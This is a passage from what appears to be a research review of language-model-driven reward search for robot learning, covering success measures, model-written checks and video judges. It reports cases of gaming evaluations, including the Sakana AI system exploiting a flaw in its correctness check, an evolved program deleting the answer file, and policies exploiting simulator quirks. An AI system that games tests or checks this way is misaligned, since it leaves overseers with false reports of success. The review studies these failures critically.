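Hazra and colleagues attribute these results to how informative the feedback was. For the humanoid and the door, the automatic feedback was sparse, while people could point to particular aspects of the behaviour that needed work. They think automatic feedback helped more in driving because it covered collisions, speed and position. But the ranking and the feedback text changed together, so we can't tell from the experiment which one produced the gain. Separating them would take two more versions, one with human rankings and automatic statistics and one with automatic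 rankings and human comments. Training for the driving task takes about 50 hours per generation on 16 high-end graphics processors, and Hazra and colleagues report only two random seeds.

*ICPL*, by Yu, Tan and colleagues, also has people compare videos of trained policies, and a language model uses their preferences to rewrite the reward code. The paper demonstrates the method in a study with synthetic preferences. If a programmed measure generated those preferences, as is usual, the study tests how efficiently a search can use comparisons, but not whether human judgement avoids the faults of a formula.

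#### A driving score that barely registers a crash

Another test by Hazra and colleagues shows a weakness in the driving measure. They used the best rewards from the searches to train new policies in two new simulated environments. In the busier one, where several other cars were manoeuvring, the policy trained on REvolve's reward scored 0.68 and a human driver scored 0.75.

The two scores are close, but the human completed all 1,000 steps of every attempt, while the policy's attempts lasted 135 steps on average. An attempt ends early when the car crashes or breaks the speed limits. If the score is an average over the steps driven, the −1 for a collision lowers the average of 135 steps by only about 0.01, so selection on this score would barely favour a car that keeps going over one that crashes. Multiplying the average by the share of the attempt completed would give 0.75 for the human and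 about 0.09 for the policy.

### High simulated scores on a real robot

A search can also exploit the simulator in which F is measured. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, adapted Eureka to train policies for real robots and showed how far the simulated and real results can differ. One task was to make a small robot dog move forward at 2 metres per second. At each step, F adds

exp(−(v − 2)² / 0.25)

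where v is the forward speed. A step at exactly 2 metres per second earns 1, and a step at 1.5 or 2.5 earns 0.37.

They ran the reward search with two different task descriptions and the same F. One asked only for the target speed. The other also asked for steady movement, a torso height of about 0.34 metres, a level body, smooth leg movements, and joints that stay away from their limits. They then ran the resulting policies on a real robot over a five-metre track.

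| Task description | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Target speed only | 1.83 | 0.00 |
| Target speed and safety instructions | 1.70 | 1.21 |

At these average speeds, F would give about 0.89 per step to the policy from the speed-only description and about 0.70 to the other. If both rewards had been in the same search, it would have selected the one from the speed-only description, whose policy could not walk at all outside the simulator. Ma and colleagues explain that a policy can often raise its simulated score by overexerting the motors or moving unnaturally, so the search favours rewards without safety terms.

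The speed-only reward subtracted penalties for abrupt changes of action and for rotation of the body from the speed term, so a policy could outweigh them by moving fast enough. The reward from the longer description multiplied its terms for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. If any joint passed its limit, the reward for that step was 0 at any speed. The two rewards differed both in their terms and in how they combined them, and the experiment did not separate the effects of these differences.

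The safety instructions worked without any change to F. They led the language model to propose mostly safer rewards for F to rank. This remedy is easy to apply, but selection still depends on speed alone. If a later candidate dropped one of the safety terms and came closer to 2 metres per second in simulation, it would win.

F itself can block other exploits. When a robotic hand turns a cube, F counts rotation only up to 0.25 radians per second. Ma and colleagues put the same figure in the task description because inaccuracies in the simulator produce extreme readings of rotation speed. With the cap in F, a candidate gains nothing from those readings. The robot dog's target speed has a similar effect, because a policy that reached 3 metres per second through a quirk of the simulated physics would earn only about 0.02 per step. Eureka's humanoid measure, by contrast, has no upper limit, so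 any trick that makes the robot faster raises its score.

### Exploits in other kinds of search

Researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures met this problem long before anyone used language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic et al., 2018) collects many cases. In the 1990s, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed over the ground, expecting them to evolve ways of walking or crawling. Some instead grew into tall, rigid towers that fell over, which moved them quickly for as long as the test lasted. Sims then let each body settle before the test began.

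Other cases involve software. One system evolved repairs for a faulty sorting program, and its fitness test checked whether the output was in order. An evolved version passed by returning an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, programs scored well if their output matched the correct answers in a file. One program deleted the file, and after that, it and other programs got perfect scores.

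Searches driven by language models produce similar results. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system, which combined language models with evolutionary search, had sped up code for graphics processors by 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers found that some of the code was no faster than the original. The company then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let programs avoid the check for correct results. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe loopholes in their work with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for programs and mathematical constructions. When their checker tested only a limited number of points for a condition that had to hold everywhere, the search could find constructions that passed the check but broke the condition.

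Reward search is less exposed to the cruder exploits. Separate code computes F from the policy's behaviour, so a generated reward has no obvious way to tamper with the test. The remaining risk, as with Sims's falling towers, is that the policy really achieves a high F, but through behaviour nobody wanted.

### Using F both to select and to report

Eureka's comparison with human-written rewards uses the same F that selected Eureka's rewards. The five fresh runs remove most of the luck, but the comparison is still uneven because the search picks the best of up to 400 candidates for each task, while the benchmark has one human reward. If that human reward were just another draw from the same pool and F measured quality perfectly, the best of 400 candidates would beat it 400 times out of 401. The result is therefore weak evidence that a language model writes a better reward than a person in one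 attempt. It does support Ma and colleagues' claim that the whole procedure produces better rewards as measured by F.

The benchmark's designers may also have wanted things that F does not measure. They could watch their policies and adjust the reward until the movement looked right, even if this lowered the success rate slightly. In a comparison on F alone, any such adjustment makes their reward look worse. The comparison also cannot show whether a high score reflects the whole task. In the water-pouring task, one step of improvement on the human reward raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.91. F tests only the position of the kettle's spout, so this increase does not show how much water the hands poured.

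Statistical tests on F have the same limit. Ma and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals for the two-handed tasks, based on 100 runs per method, and conclude that Eureka's advantage is statistically significant. The intervals reflect the variation between training runs, not the gap between F and what a user would want.

The same issue arises on real robots when researchers choose a winner by the result they report. In the DrEureka experiments, Ma and colleagues kept a single reward for each task and trained 16 policies under different random variations of the simulated physics, then ran all 16 on the robot and reported both the best and the average. In the cube task, the best policy turned the cube 9.39 radians in 20 seconds and the average was 4.67, against 3.24 for the human-designed set-up. On average, though, the 16 policies dropped the cube after about 16 seconds, while the human-designed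 one held it for the full 20. The average better indicates how the method would perform without testing on the robot, and reporting both shows how much choosing a winner adds.

Researchers had tuned the PPO settings for the human rewards, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction, against Eureka. Ma and colleagues suggest that this tuning is why training curves are less smooth with Eureka's rewards. With settings tuned to Eureka's rewards, the gap on F might have been wider. Nobody has measured either bias, so we can't assume that they cancel. A fairer test would tune the settings separately for each reward, give the human reward a search of similar size over its weights, and score the results on a measure that neither side had used for selection.

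The driving experiment by Hazra and colleagues meets part of this standard. They had tuned the weights of the expert's reward against F, and the searches still produced rewards with higher scores. In the quieter of the two new environments, the policy trained on the human-guided Eureka reward scored 0.73 and the one trained on the expert's reward scored 0.71, a difference smaller than the reported variation. The policy trained on REvolve's reward was still clearly ahead, at 0.86.

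## Success measures written or judged by models

Some systems try to avoid a hand-written F. In one approach, a language model reads a description of the task and writes the measure as code. In another, a model examines records or videos of the trained policies and decides which behaves best, so the search needs no formula.

### A language model writes the measure

Cardenoso and Caarls used the metrics they wrote for the cabinet and the pole to check their own system, LEARN-Opt (November 2025), which has to work without those metrics. It takes two texts as input. One is the task objective, in the same words that Eureka uses. The other describes the robot or machine by explaining what each number in the state and the action means, how an attempt starts, and when it ends. LEARN-Opt is not given the environment's code.

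The search for rewards follows Eureka's loop, with eight candidates per round for five rounds, but the evaluation is new. After the first eight policies have run, the system builds a measure to apply to the resulting tables of raw data, which have a column for every state and action variable.

1. **Planning.** A planner, which is a language model with its own prompt, reasons about what a good policy would do and proposes a metric.
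2. **Coding.** A coder, another prompt, turns the metric into a Python function that reads the tables and returns a number. The system tests the function on sample data before accepting it.
3. **Ranking.** The coder writes a second function that sorts the candidates by those numbers. The two functions together form an analyser.
4. **Voting.** The system repeats these steps until it has three analysers. Each picks its favourite candidate, and the majority decides.

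The same three analysers judge every later round, so scores from different rounds are comparable, but a misreading of the task in the first round lasts for the whole search. Voting reduces mistakes only if the analysers make different ones. If each picks the right candidate 70% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of the three are right 78% of the time. But the same model writes all three from the same text, so they may share a mistake. If all three measure a running robot by its average speed and ignore falls, voting won't correct the error.

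Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five simulated tasks, using gpt-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model. They trained policies on each final reward with four new random seeds and scored the policies with their own metrics. Lower scores are better for the pole and the quadcopter.

| Task and metric | Simulator's default reward | Eureka, best run | LEARN-Opt, best run | Eureka, average run | LEARN-Opt, average run |
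|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole: squared angle (thousandths) | 4.80 | 4.52 | 3.40 | 5.02 | 5.59 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 7.82 | 8.07 | 5.55 | 5.30 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 5.90 | 5.42 | 3.99 | 4.46 |
| Cabinet: share of steps open | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

LEARN-Opt's best run beat Eureka's on three tasks and was slightly behind on the other two. On all five tasks, the average run of each system was worse than the default reward that came with the simulator, so someone who ran either system once should expect a worse reward than the default. The small search may be part of the reason, since each run in this comparison trained 40 candidates, compared with 400 per task in Eureka's original experiments.

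The "best run" columns also depend on a hand-written measure, because Cardenoso and Caarls used their own metrics to find the best of the ten runs. Each run of LEARN-Opt builds its own analysers, so two runs may measure different things on different scales. A user without a metric would need another way to choose among the ten rewards, such as applying one set of analysers to all of them, which the experiments did not try. The results are good evidence that a search without F can find strong rewards, but weaker evidence that it can identify which ones are strong.

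In a further experiment, Cardenoso and Caarls replaced the analysers with their own metrics and left the rest of LEARN-Opt unchanged. The ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 2.50 to 0.41. The quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. Results for the humanoid and the cabinet barely changed, and results for the pole got worse. The generated measure therefore made the search much less consistent on some tasks, while on others something else limited the results.

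Cardenoso and Caarls also counted how often the analysers chose the same candidate as the hand-written metrics, using 150 sets of results from the ant, humanoid and cabinet tasks. Agreement improved with more analysers, up to three, and declined when each analyser combined more metrics. The decline does not necessarily mean the extra metrics were bad, because an analyser that also considers smooth movement will sometimes disagree with a metric that measures only speed, and this test counts every disagreement as an error. They used the results to settle on three analysers with one metric each, so hand-written metrics influenced the design of the version meant to do without them.

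### A model compares the policies

Some goals are hard to turn into a formula. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (November 2025), the goal is an agent that will "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, a language model writes ten rewards, a filter keeps five, and the system trains an agent on each. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, then compares the agents in all ten possible pairs. The winner's reward goes into the next prompt, along with a person's comments on how the winner drove.

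The filter saves training time by testing each reward against judgements from earlier rounds. For each judgement, it calculates the reward that the two recorded drives would have earned and checks whether the drive the model preferred would have earned more. A reward that agrees with eight of ten past judgements gets a coefficient of (2 × 8 − 10)/10 = 0.6, and one that agrees with half gets 0. The filter was probably of little use in these experiments, because the coefficient predicted which agents the model would prefer only after about 100 judgements, and each run had collected 30 by the start of its last round.

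A race is too long for the model to watch in full, so the system takes only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever is shorter, and cuts it into 15-second clips. For each clip, the model receives images and numerical game data from both agents and describes how they drove. The model then receives all the descriptions in a second prompt and must choose the better agent, without declaring a tie.

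The Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning comparisons into a ranking, gives each agent a strength b and assumes that agent i beats agent j with probability bᵢ/(bᵢ + bⱼ). Fitting the model finds the strengths that make the observed judgements most likely, and these strengths give the ranking. When every agent meets every other exactly once, as here, counting wins gives the same order. The model would make more difference if some pairs were missing.

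#### Agreement with people

To check the judge, ten people who knew the game compared pairs of agents from ten randomly chosen rounds, without seeing the model's choices. Two people agreed with each other on 78.5% of pairs, which is roughly the highest agreement any judge could reach with people. The model agreed with people on 74.1%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model's agreement was about 85% of the way from guessing to human agreement.

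Most of that accuracy came from the game's numerical data. The model agreed with people 71.5% of the time when given only the data and 63.0% when given only the video, even though people judged from video alone. A camera pointed at a robot can't supply exact positions and speeds as a racing game can for every car, so the lower figure may better indicate how well this method would work with robots.

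#### What the judge could not do alone

The experiments compared the full system with two reduced versions over ten runs each. The table also gives the number of final agents that finished ahead of GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent that Sony AI trained with a reward refined by experts. An agent is valid if its time in collisions and its time off the track are each no higher than the highest among five GT Sophy agents.

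| Version | Who picks the winner | Who comments on it | Valid agents | Better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Vision-language model | A person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round | No choice to make | A person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No human comments | Vision-language model | Language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Human comments seem to have mattered more than model selection for keeping agents within the rules. All ten agents were valid with both, eight with comments alone, and three with selection alone. With only ten runs per condition, the difference between eight and three could be chance, but the difference between ten and three is much less likely to be. The comments came from one of the system's developers, so the experiments do not show how well the system would work with an ordinary player's comments.

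The Gran Turismo researchers also changed the final test after watching their agents. Earlier work on racing agents used collision time as a measure of sportsmanship. The researchers added time off the track because they saw some agents gain places by taking illegal shortcuts. The prompts that asked the language model to plan or revise the rewards already defined a car as out of bounds if any tyre left the racing area, and all 200 rewards that the researchers analysed from the full system included a penalty for leaving the track. A missing rule therefore probably did not cause the shortcuts. The penalties may have been too small compared with the reward for gaining places.

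### Scoring the parts of a task from video

Lee and colleagues address a different weakness of F. A policy can reach the goal in a way that the instruction rules out and still count as a success. In their main example, a simulated humanoid has to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Eureka's policies got the package there by kicking or throwing it.

The Reward Design Agent replaces the success rate with scores for parts of the task. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, such as placing both hands on the back of the box. After the policies are trained, it looks at images from three attempts by each one, scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains each score. The candidate with the highest average wins the round. The explanations guide the next version of the reward, and the model may also reword a subtask that proved too vague.

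For the package, this process corrected a fault that the success rate could not show. An early policy delivered the box every time by leaning its torso on it. After detecting the weak hand contact, the model rewrote the subtask to require both palms on the box and multiplied the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so pushing with one hand or the chest earned little. Over five rounds, the policy's score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, while Eureka's policy scored 0.28.

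That score, the alignment rate, comes from another model, GPT-4.1, which rates five videos of each finished policy four times each on a five-point scale. Lee and colleagues convert the ratings to a range from 0 to 1. The table shows the averages over 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks, next to the success rates from the benchmarks' own code.

| Reward | Tabletop: alignment | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
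|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Benchmark's shaped reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Benchmark's success signal | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

On the humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent followed the instructions better but succeeded less often. The basketball task shows why the alignment scores should be read with care. The agent's policies got a perfect alignment score of 1.00 there, but the benchmark's code recorded no successes. Lee and colleagues report that rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it at the basket, so the judge apparently gave full marks to a layup without a shot. Without basketball, the agent's average alignment on the humanoid tasks would be 0.60 against Eureka's 0.46, a smaller but still clear lead.

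The hardest tabletop task, plugging in a charger, has a similar mismatch. The robot has to get the charger within 5 mm of its final position. The agent's policies scored 1.00 for alignment and 0.67 for success, perhaps because a few millimetres are hard to see in a video.

The judge in this system is also less independent of the rewards than F is in Eureka. The prompt shows the model the candidate's reward code and component values along with the images, and asks it to cite evidence from both the images and the reward information. A reward with a generous component for upright posture could therefore make its own policy look better. Seeing the reward information can also be useful, as in one published analysis where the model marked a policy down because the reward's success bonus had never appeared.

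### How accurate model-made measures are

#### Checks written as code

Language models now write short success checks for simulated tasks quite accurately. *SEES* (2026) describes a system that trains household robots in simulation on the steps they most often fail. For each step, GPT-5.6-Sol receives the instruction, the names of the relevant objects, and documentation for functions that report on the simulator's state, such as whether the robot is grasping an object. The model then writes a function that returns true when the step is complete. The training reward is 1 when this function has returned true three times in a row and 0 otherwise.

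The researchers tested these functions on 900 recorded attempts at 18 kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa365 benchmark and compared the results with the benchmark's official checks. The two gave the same final result on 95.9% of attempts. They agreed completely on 13 tasks, and agreement averaged about 85% on the other five. A user with a new task would not know in advance which of these two groups it would fall into.

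The comparison assumes that the official checks are correct, which is not always true. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, looked for errors in the hand-written checks of three robot benchmarks, including RoboCasa365. They call it a phantom success when a check passes an attempt that does not fulfil the instruction, and a silent failure when it rejects one that does. Their system has a language model read the instruction and the check separately and guess where the two might disagree. The system then builds each suspected case in the simulator and runs the original check on it. Finally, a vision-language model that has not seen the code judges from pictures of the scene whether the robot did the task.

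The audit covered 142 tasks and found 61 errors in 49 of them. Of these errors, 40 were phantom successes and 21 were silent failures. One check counted a bottle as shaken once the robot had lifted it 3 cm. Another counted a mouse as placed on its stand while the gripper still held it 21 cm above, because the check read the command to open the gripper instead of the position of the fingers.

In RoboCasa365, 17 of the 18 errors were phantom successes, usually because the check omitted a condition in the instruction. On these attempts, the comparison in *SEES* would count a model-written check as wrong if it included the missing condition and as right if it omitted the same condition, so the true accuracy could be higher or lower than 95.9%. These errors can matter more than the gap between the two kinds of check. When Song and colleagues repaired the checks and rescored the same attempts,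 the result changed for up to 9.1% of a policy's attempts.

Neither test measures what happens when a search optimises against a model-written check. The recorded kitchen attempts came from a policy that had not trained on the new functions, so training had not pushed it towards the states where the functions were wrong. A policy that does train on them may reach those states. *SEES* offers some reassurance, because its trained policies also did better on complete household tasks scored by the official checks. With one of the two base models, success on tasks not used in training rose from 3.5% to 6.1%.

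#### Judgements from video

Models that judge from video are considerably less accurate. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on recordings of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public collections, asking whether each attempt had succeeded. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. Guessing scores 0.50. Five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Newer general-purpose models may do better.

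Accuracy depended mostly on what the judge had to see. The models reliably detected when an object had moved to the wrong place, but they were close to guessing when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone all the way in. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks of this kind. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to label the attempt a success, and longer reasoning did not fix this. Cropping the video to the area that decided the outcome improved the best model's score by 2.4 percentage points. The audit by Song and colleagues similarly aims its cameras at the relevant objects.

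Other researchers have found the same bias. *VLAW* (2026), which trains robot policies partly inside a learned simulation, used a small vision-language model to label attempts and found that direct yes-or-no answers produced too many false successes. In a check on 40 attempts that people had labelled, counting an attempt as successful only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these errors. In *SEES*, a vision-language model had to decide when a kitchen step was finished. It wrongly reported success in 17.7% of 243 attempts, compared with 3.3% for a small network trained on the robot policy's internal features.

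Training a judge on one robot can help on that robot. *RoboJev* (2026) reports 95.2% balanced accuracy on new recordings from the robot arm the judge was tested on. But on at least one kind of recording not used in its training, the judge ranked outcomes slightly less well than the model it started from.

A judge that is wrong a quarter of the time can still rank policies correctly if its error rates are the same for every policy. For example, a judge that passes 85% of real successes and 31% of failures has a balanced accuracy of 0.77. A policy that always fails would score 0.31, and one that succeeds half the time would score 0.58 (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.31), so the better policy would rank higher. But a third policy might always stop the peg just short of the hole, and the judge might pass 60% of these failures because they look like successes. That policy would score 0.60 and win the search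 without ever completing the task. A large search is more likely to turn up such a policy, as with the humanoid that throws itself forward.

### Where people still say what success is

People supplied part of the definition of success in all of these systems, though at different points. The table includes CARD, an older system from 2024.

| System | Text that people wrote | Human input during the search | Final check |
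|---|---|---|---|
| LEARN-Opt | Task objective and system description | None | Hand-written metrics |
| Gran Turismo | Goal and out-of-bounds rule | Comments after each round | Finishing place, with limits on collisions and time off the track |
| Reward Design Agent | Instruction | The benchmark's success code and success rate, in the prompts | The same success code, and a second model's ratings |
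| CARD | Task description | Success labels and success rate | The benchmark's success rate |

#### In the text

The written descriptions can contain most of a success measure. LEARN-Opt's description of the pole task equates keeping the pole upright with a pole angle of zero, which is most of the metric that Cardenoso and Caarls wrote for the task, so the planner had little left to work out. Cardenoso and Caarls adapted these descriptions from public documentation and the simulator's source code, which requires knowledge of the task even if it requires no programming.

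A good description may also explain some of LEARN-Opt's success. Its clearest lead over Eureka was on the cabinet task, where results hardly changed when hand-written metrics replaced the generated ones. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's poor result there to a gap between the task objective and the source code in its prompt. This suggests that LEARN-Opt's lead came from its fuller description, not from how it measured success.

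In the Reward Design Agent, the instruction also determines what the judge checks. The humanoid benchmark had no written task descriptions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them. Their description of the package task requires the humanoid to stand behind the package and keep contact with it, which the benchmark's success code does not test. The video judge could penalise throwing the package only because the description asked for pushing.

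#### In the labels

CARD depends on knowing which attempts succeeded, although it seems at first to avoid F. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the system to reduce the number of training runs and language model queries. CARD writes one reward at a time and revises it twice. Before training on a revised reward, it runs a test called trajectory preference evaluation, which calculates what the new reward would have given recorded attempts from earlier training. If successful attempts earn more than failed ones in at least about 80% of comparisons, CARD trains a policy on the reward. Otherwise it skips training and tells the language model that the reward puts attempts in the wrong order.

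CARD's test needs to know which attempts succeeded, and those labels come from the benchmark. A yes-or-no label on each attempt gives the same information as the F that Eureka used for most of its tasks. Sun and colleagues nevertheless say that the test needs no "ground-truth reward", meaning the benchmark's own score for the task. CARD also puts the success rate during training, and success flags for individual attempts, into the prompts. If no early attempt succeeds, the test has nothing to compare, so it can't be used on tasks where every score is zero.

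Sun and colleagues' test compares the average reward per step, because successful attempts often end early and a failed attempt that runs to the time limit can collect more reward in total. As printed, however, the formula discounts later rewards before dividing by the number of steps. With a discount of 0.99, a reward that gives 1 at every step, whatever the robot does, averages 0.83 over a successful attempt of 40 steps and 0.63 over a failed attempt of 100. If the code follows the printed formula, a reward with no information about the task could therefore pass the test.

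CARD still performed well on 12 simulated tasks. It matched or beat the experts' rewards on ten of them and used about 14,000 language model tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. It achieved this efficiency by using the success labels to avoid wasted training. That is a good reason to have labels, but it isn't evidence that a search can work without them.

#### In the final check

Nearly all the published results come from measures that people wrote, including the benchmark checks in which Song and colleagues found errors. The exception is the Reward Design Agent's alignment ratings, which a model produced, and the basketball result shows the risk of relying on such ratings alone. The model that selected policies and the model that rated them also came from the same company and received the same instruction. The second model is likely to rate highly a policy that the first one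 chose, so the ratings probably overstate how well the system performs.

Two other Gran Turismo behaviours, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible, had no numerical check. One run of the system was enough to produce an agent for each. The researchers watched the agents and judged that both had succeeded, but they say they cannot tell how close either is to the best possible performance.

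## Has the specification only been moved into the success measure?

Every system described so far relies on people to define success, whether in a formula, a written description or a choice between videos. Some researchers therefore doubt that reward search saves much work, since the designer still has to specify the task, but in F instead of the reward.

### The chicken-and-egg argument

Hazra and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg dilemma". If designing a good fitness measure were feasible, they write, "one could arguably design an effective reward function just as easily". They expect the problem to be worst in tasks such as driving, where people recognise good behaviour but cannot fully put it into words. Cardenoso and Caarls make a similar point about Eureka, where the search writes the rewards but the effort goes into defining the metrics for F, which can also be hard. The Gran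 Turismo researchers add that success may be too vague or too complex to define as a number.

All three groups use the point to motivate systems that do without a hand-written F. As a general argument against reward search, it has three premises:

1. A reward search needs a measure of which trained policy is better.
2. The policy that the search finds can be no better than that measure.
3. Writing a good measure is about as hard as writing a good reward.

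If all of these claims are true, the search saves the designer no work and captures the designer's wishes no better than a hand-written reward would. The argument depends mostly on the claim about difficulty, because a search that needs F, and can do no better than F, still saves work whenever F is easier to write than the reward.

### Is a good measure as hard to write as a good reward?

A person who designs a reward by hand also needs a success measure, which the comparison between writing F and writing a reward leaves out. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. Eight of them explain how the reward was designed. In all eight cases, the designers adjusted it by trial and error until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy, which they could not have recognised without some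 standard for judging it. So a hand designer needs both a standard and a reward, while the user of a search needs only the standard. The search does add one requirement, because Eureka needs the standard as code, whereas a hand designer can keep it in their head.

#### What F does not have to do

The success measure F does not have to guide learning. In Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, the rules determine who won, so nobody has to design a success measure. Mathewson (2024) recounts in *The Reward Problem* that OpenAI's researchers nevertheless trained their agents on a weighted sum of many signals from the game, with weights based partly on expert opinion and partly on results. When they gave an agent only a reward for winning and a penalty for losing, training was about ten times slower.

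F often has no weights to balance either. The cabinet measure has a single condition, whereas a reward for the same task has to balance credit for reaching, gripping and pulling. The scale of F doesn't affect which policy wins, because only how F ranks the policies matters.

F can also depend on the whole attempt, for example by giving a humanoid zero if it falls at any point. It can use information that the agent never sees, but so can a reward in a simulator. F's larger advantage is that it can be slow. A reward function runs at every step, which can mean 100 million times for one policy. A person who took one second to judge each step would need more than three years. F runs only on finished policies and a few checkpoints, so it can include a long test or a person watching a video.

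Finally, F, unlike a reward, does not have to suit a particular training algorithm. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues measured how much training settings affect the ranking of rewards in the hungry-thirsty world, with attempts of 200 steps. They tried 5,196 rewards, each a set of four numbers, and trained ten Q-learning agents on each. They ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent not hungry during training, then changed the discount from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was only 0.07. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, gave 0.11.

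Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms in pairs on a smaller set of 107 rewards, and tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 in five of the six pairs. One reward kept agents fed for an average of 232,055 steps with DDQN (a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks) and 107 steps with A2C. Some of this disagreement is noise, because ten runs give only a rough average, but the largest differences persisted when the team repeated the training many more times.

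The success measure, the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, stayed the same throughout. An engineer who switches algorithms may have to redesign a hand-written reward but can keep the success measure F and run the search again. Even if F took as long to write as one of these rewards, it could replace several of them.

#### Knowing the variables but not how to combine them

When Ma and colleagues started Eureka from the benchmark's human-written rewards, the search improved on those rewards even where they were poor.

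Ma and colleagues suggest that designers generally know which variables matter, such as the distance from hand to handle, but are less good at combining them into a reward. They argue that choosing the variables is mostly common sense, while combining them takes experience with reinforcement learning. If so, moving the specification into the success measure F helps even when the total effort stays the same, because writing F mostly takes knowledge of the task, which the person who wants the behaviour is more likely to have.

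The experiment does not isolate that explanation, because the search could add and drop variables as well as recombine them. A better test would fix the variables and vary only how people combine them. Hazra and colleagues' tuning of the expert's driving reward comes close, because it changed only the weights. Poor weights hurt performance, but equal weights on all four terms scored 0.603, the fourth-best of the 17 results, so an engineer with no special skill could have done fairly well.

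#### Experts who knew the measure

Booth and colleagues also tested 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them doctoral students, recruited from four US research universities. They told participants the measure for the hungry-thirsty world and gave each an hour to choose a reward, a training algorithm and its settings. The reward was again four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, so participants only had to combine variables that were already fixed. The ten whose agents scored highest on the measure would receive a bonus.

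The researchers then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the measure as the best possible policy. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, and 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The participants had to write a reward that worked wherever the food and water were, so more than half of them failed.

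One participant's reward shows the typical mistake:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

The participant had reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, that being both is worst, and that avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger, which is a reasonable way to rank the four situations. But the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink for ever, which collects 0.3 at nearly every step. Leaving to find food is risky, because if the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of still being able to eat when it arrives, and it loses 1 for every step on which it is both hungry and thirsty. Of the participants, 83% set their numbers by rating how good each situation was, while 30% remarked that rewards add up over time.

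Trial and error also misled some participants. Booth and colleagues took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, and retrained agents on all of their rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of them, a reward they had tried but not submitted did much better with at least one algorithm. One such reward kept the agent fed for 138,092 steps with DDQN, compared with 1,031 for the reward the participant submitted.

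The study is good evidence that a reward can be much harder to get right than the success measure. The measure fits in one short sentence, yet people with training in the field often failed to turn it into four suitable reward values. The study does not show how hard measures are to write, because the researchers supplied the measure. Booth and colleagues note that specifying the measure is often a problem in itself, and that they studied only one small environment.

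The results also partly support Hazra and colleagues' remark. In this world, the measure would have worked as the reward, with 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants also gave credit for something else. When F can train a policy, a good F is also a good reward. Writing F and writing a reward differ in difficulty when F cannot train a policy, which is when people turn to reward search.

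#### Trial and error on F

Defenders of the argument can reply that F also needs trial and error. Suppose a search returns a humanoid that throws itself forward. The designer adds a rule against falling to F, runs the search again, gets a humanoid that hops, and adds another rule. Testing a correction to a hand-written reward takes one training run, while testing a correction to F may take a whole search, which in Eureka means training up to 80 policies. The search then uses more computation, though it may still take less of the designer's time.

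Correcting F at least corrects the definition of the task. Knox and colleagues object to tuning a reward until the agent performs well, because the reward then no longer represents what the designer wants. They accept changing it when watching the agent has changed the designer's idea of the task. Booth and colleagues conclude that designers should define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the algorithm learn. Reward search keeps the two separate because it holds F fixed while it changes the reward.

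### Can the result be better than the measure?

The claim that a policy can be no better than its measure is true of a search that considers every possible policy and keeps the one with the highest F. But in reward search, F only chooses among policies that the language model's rewards have produced, so the task description and the model's background knowledge affect every candidate before F scores it.

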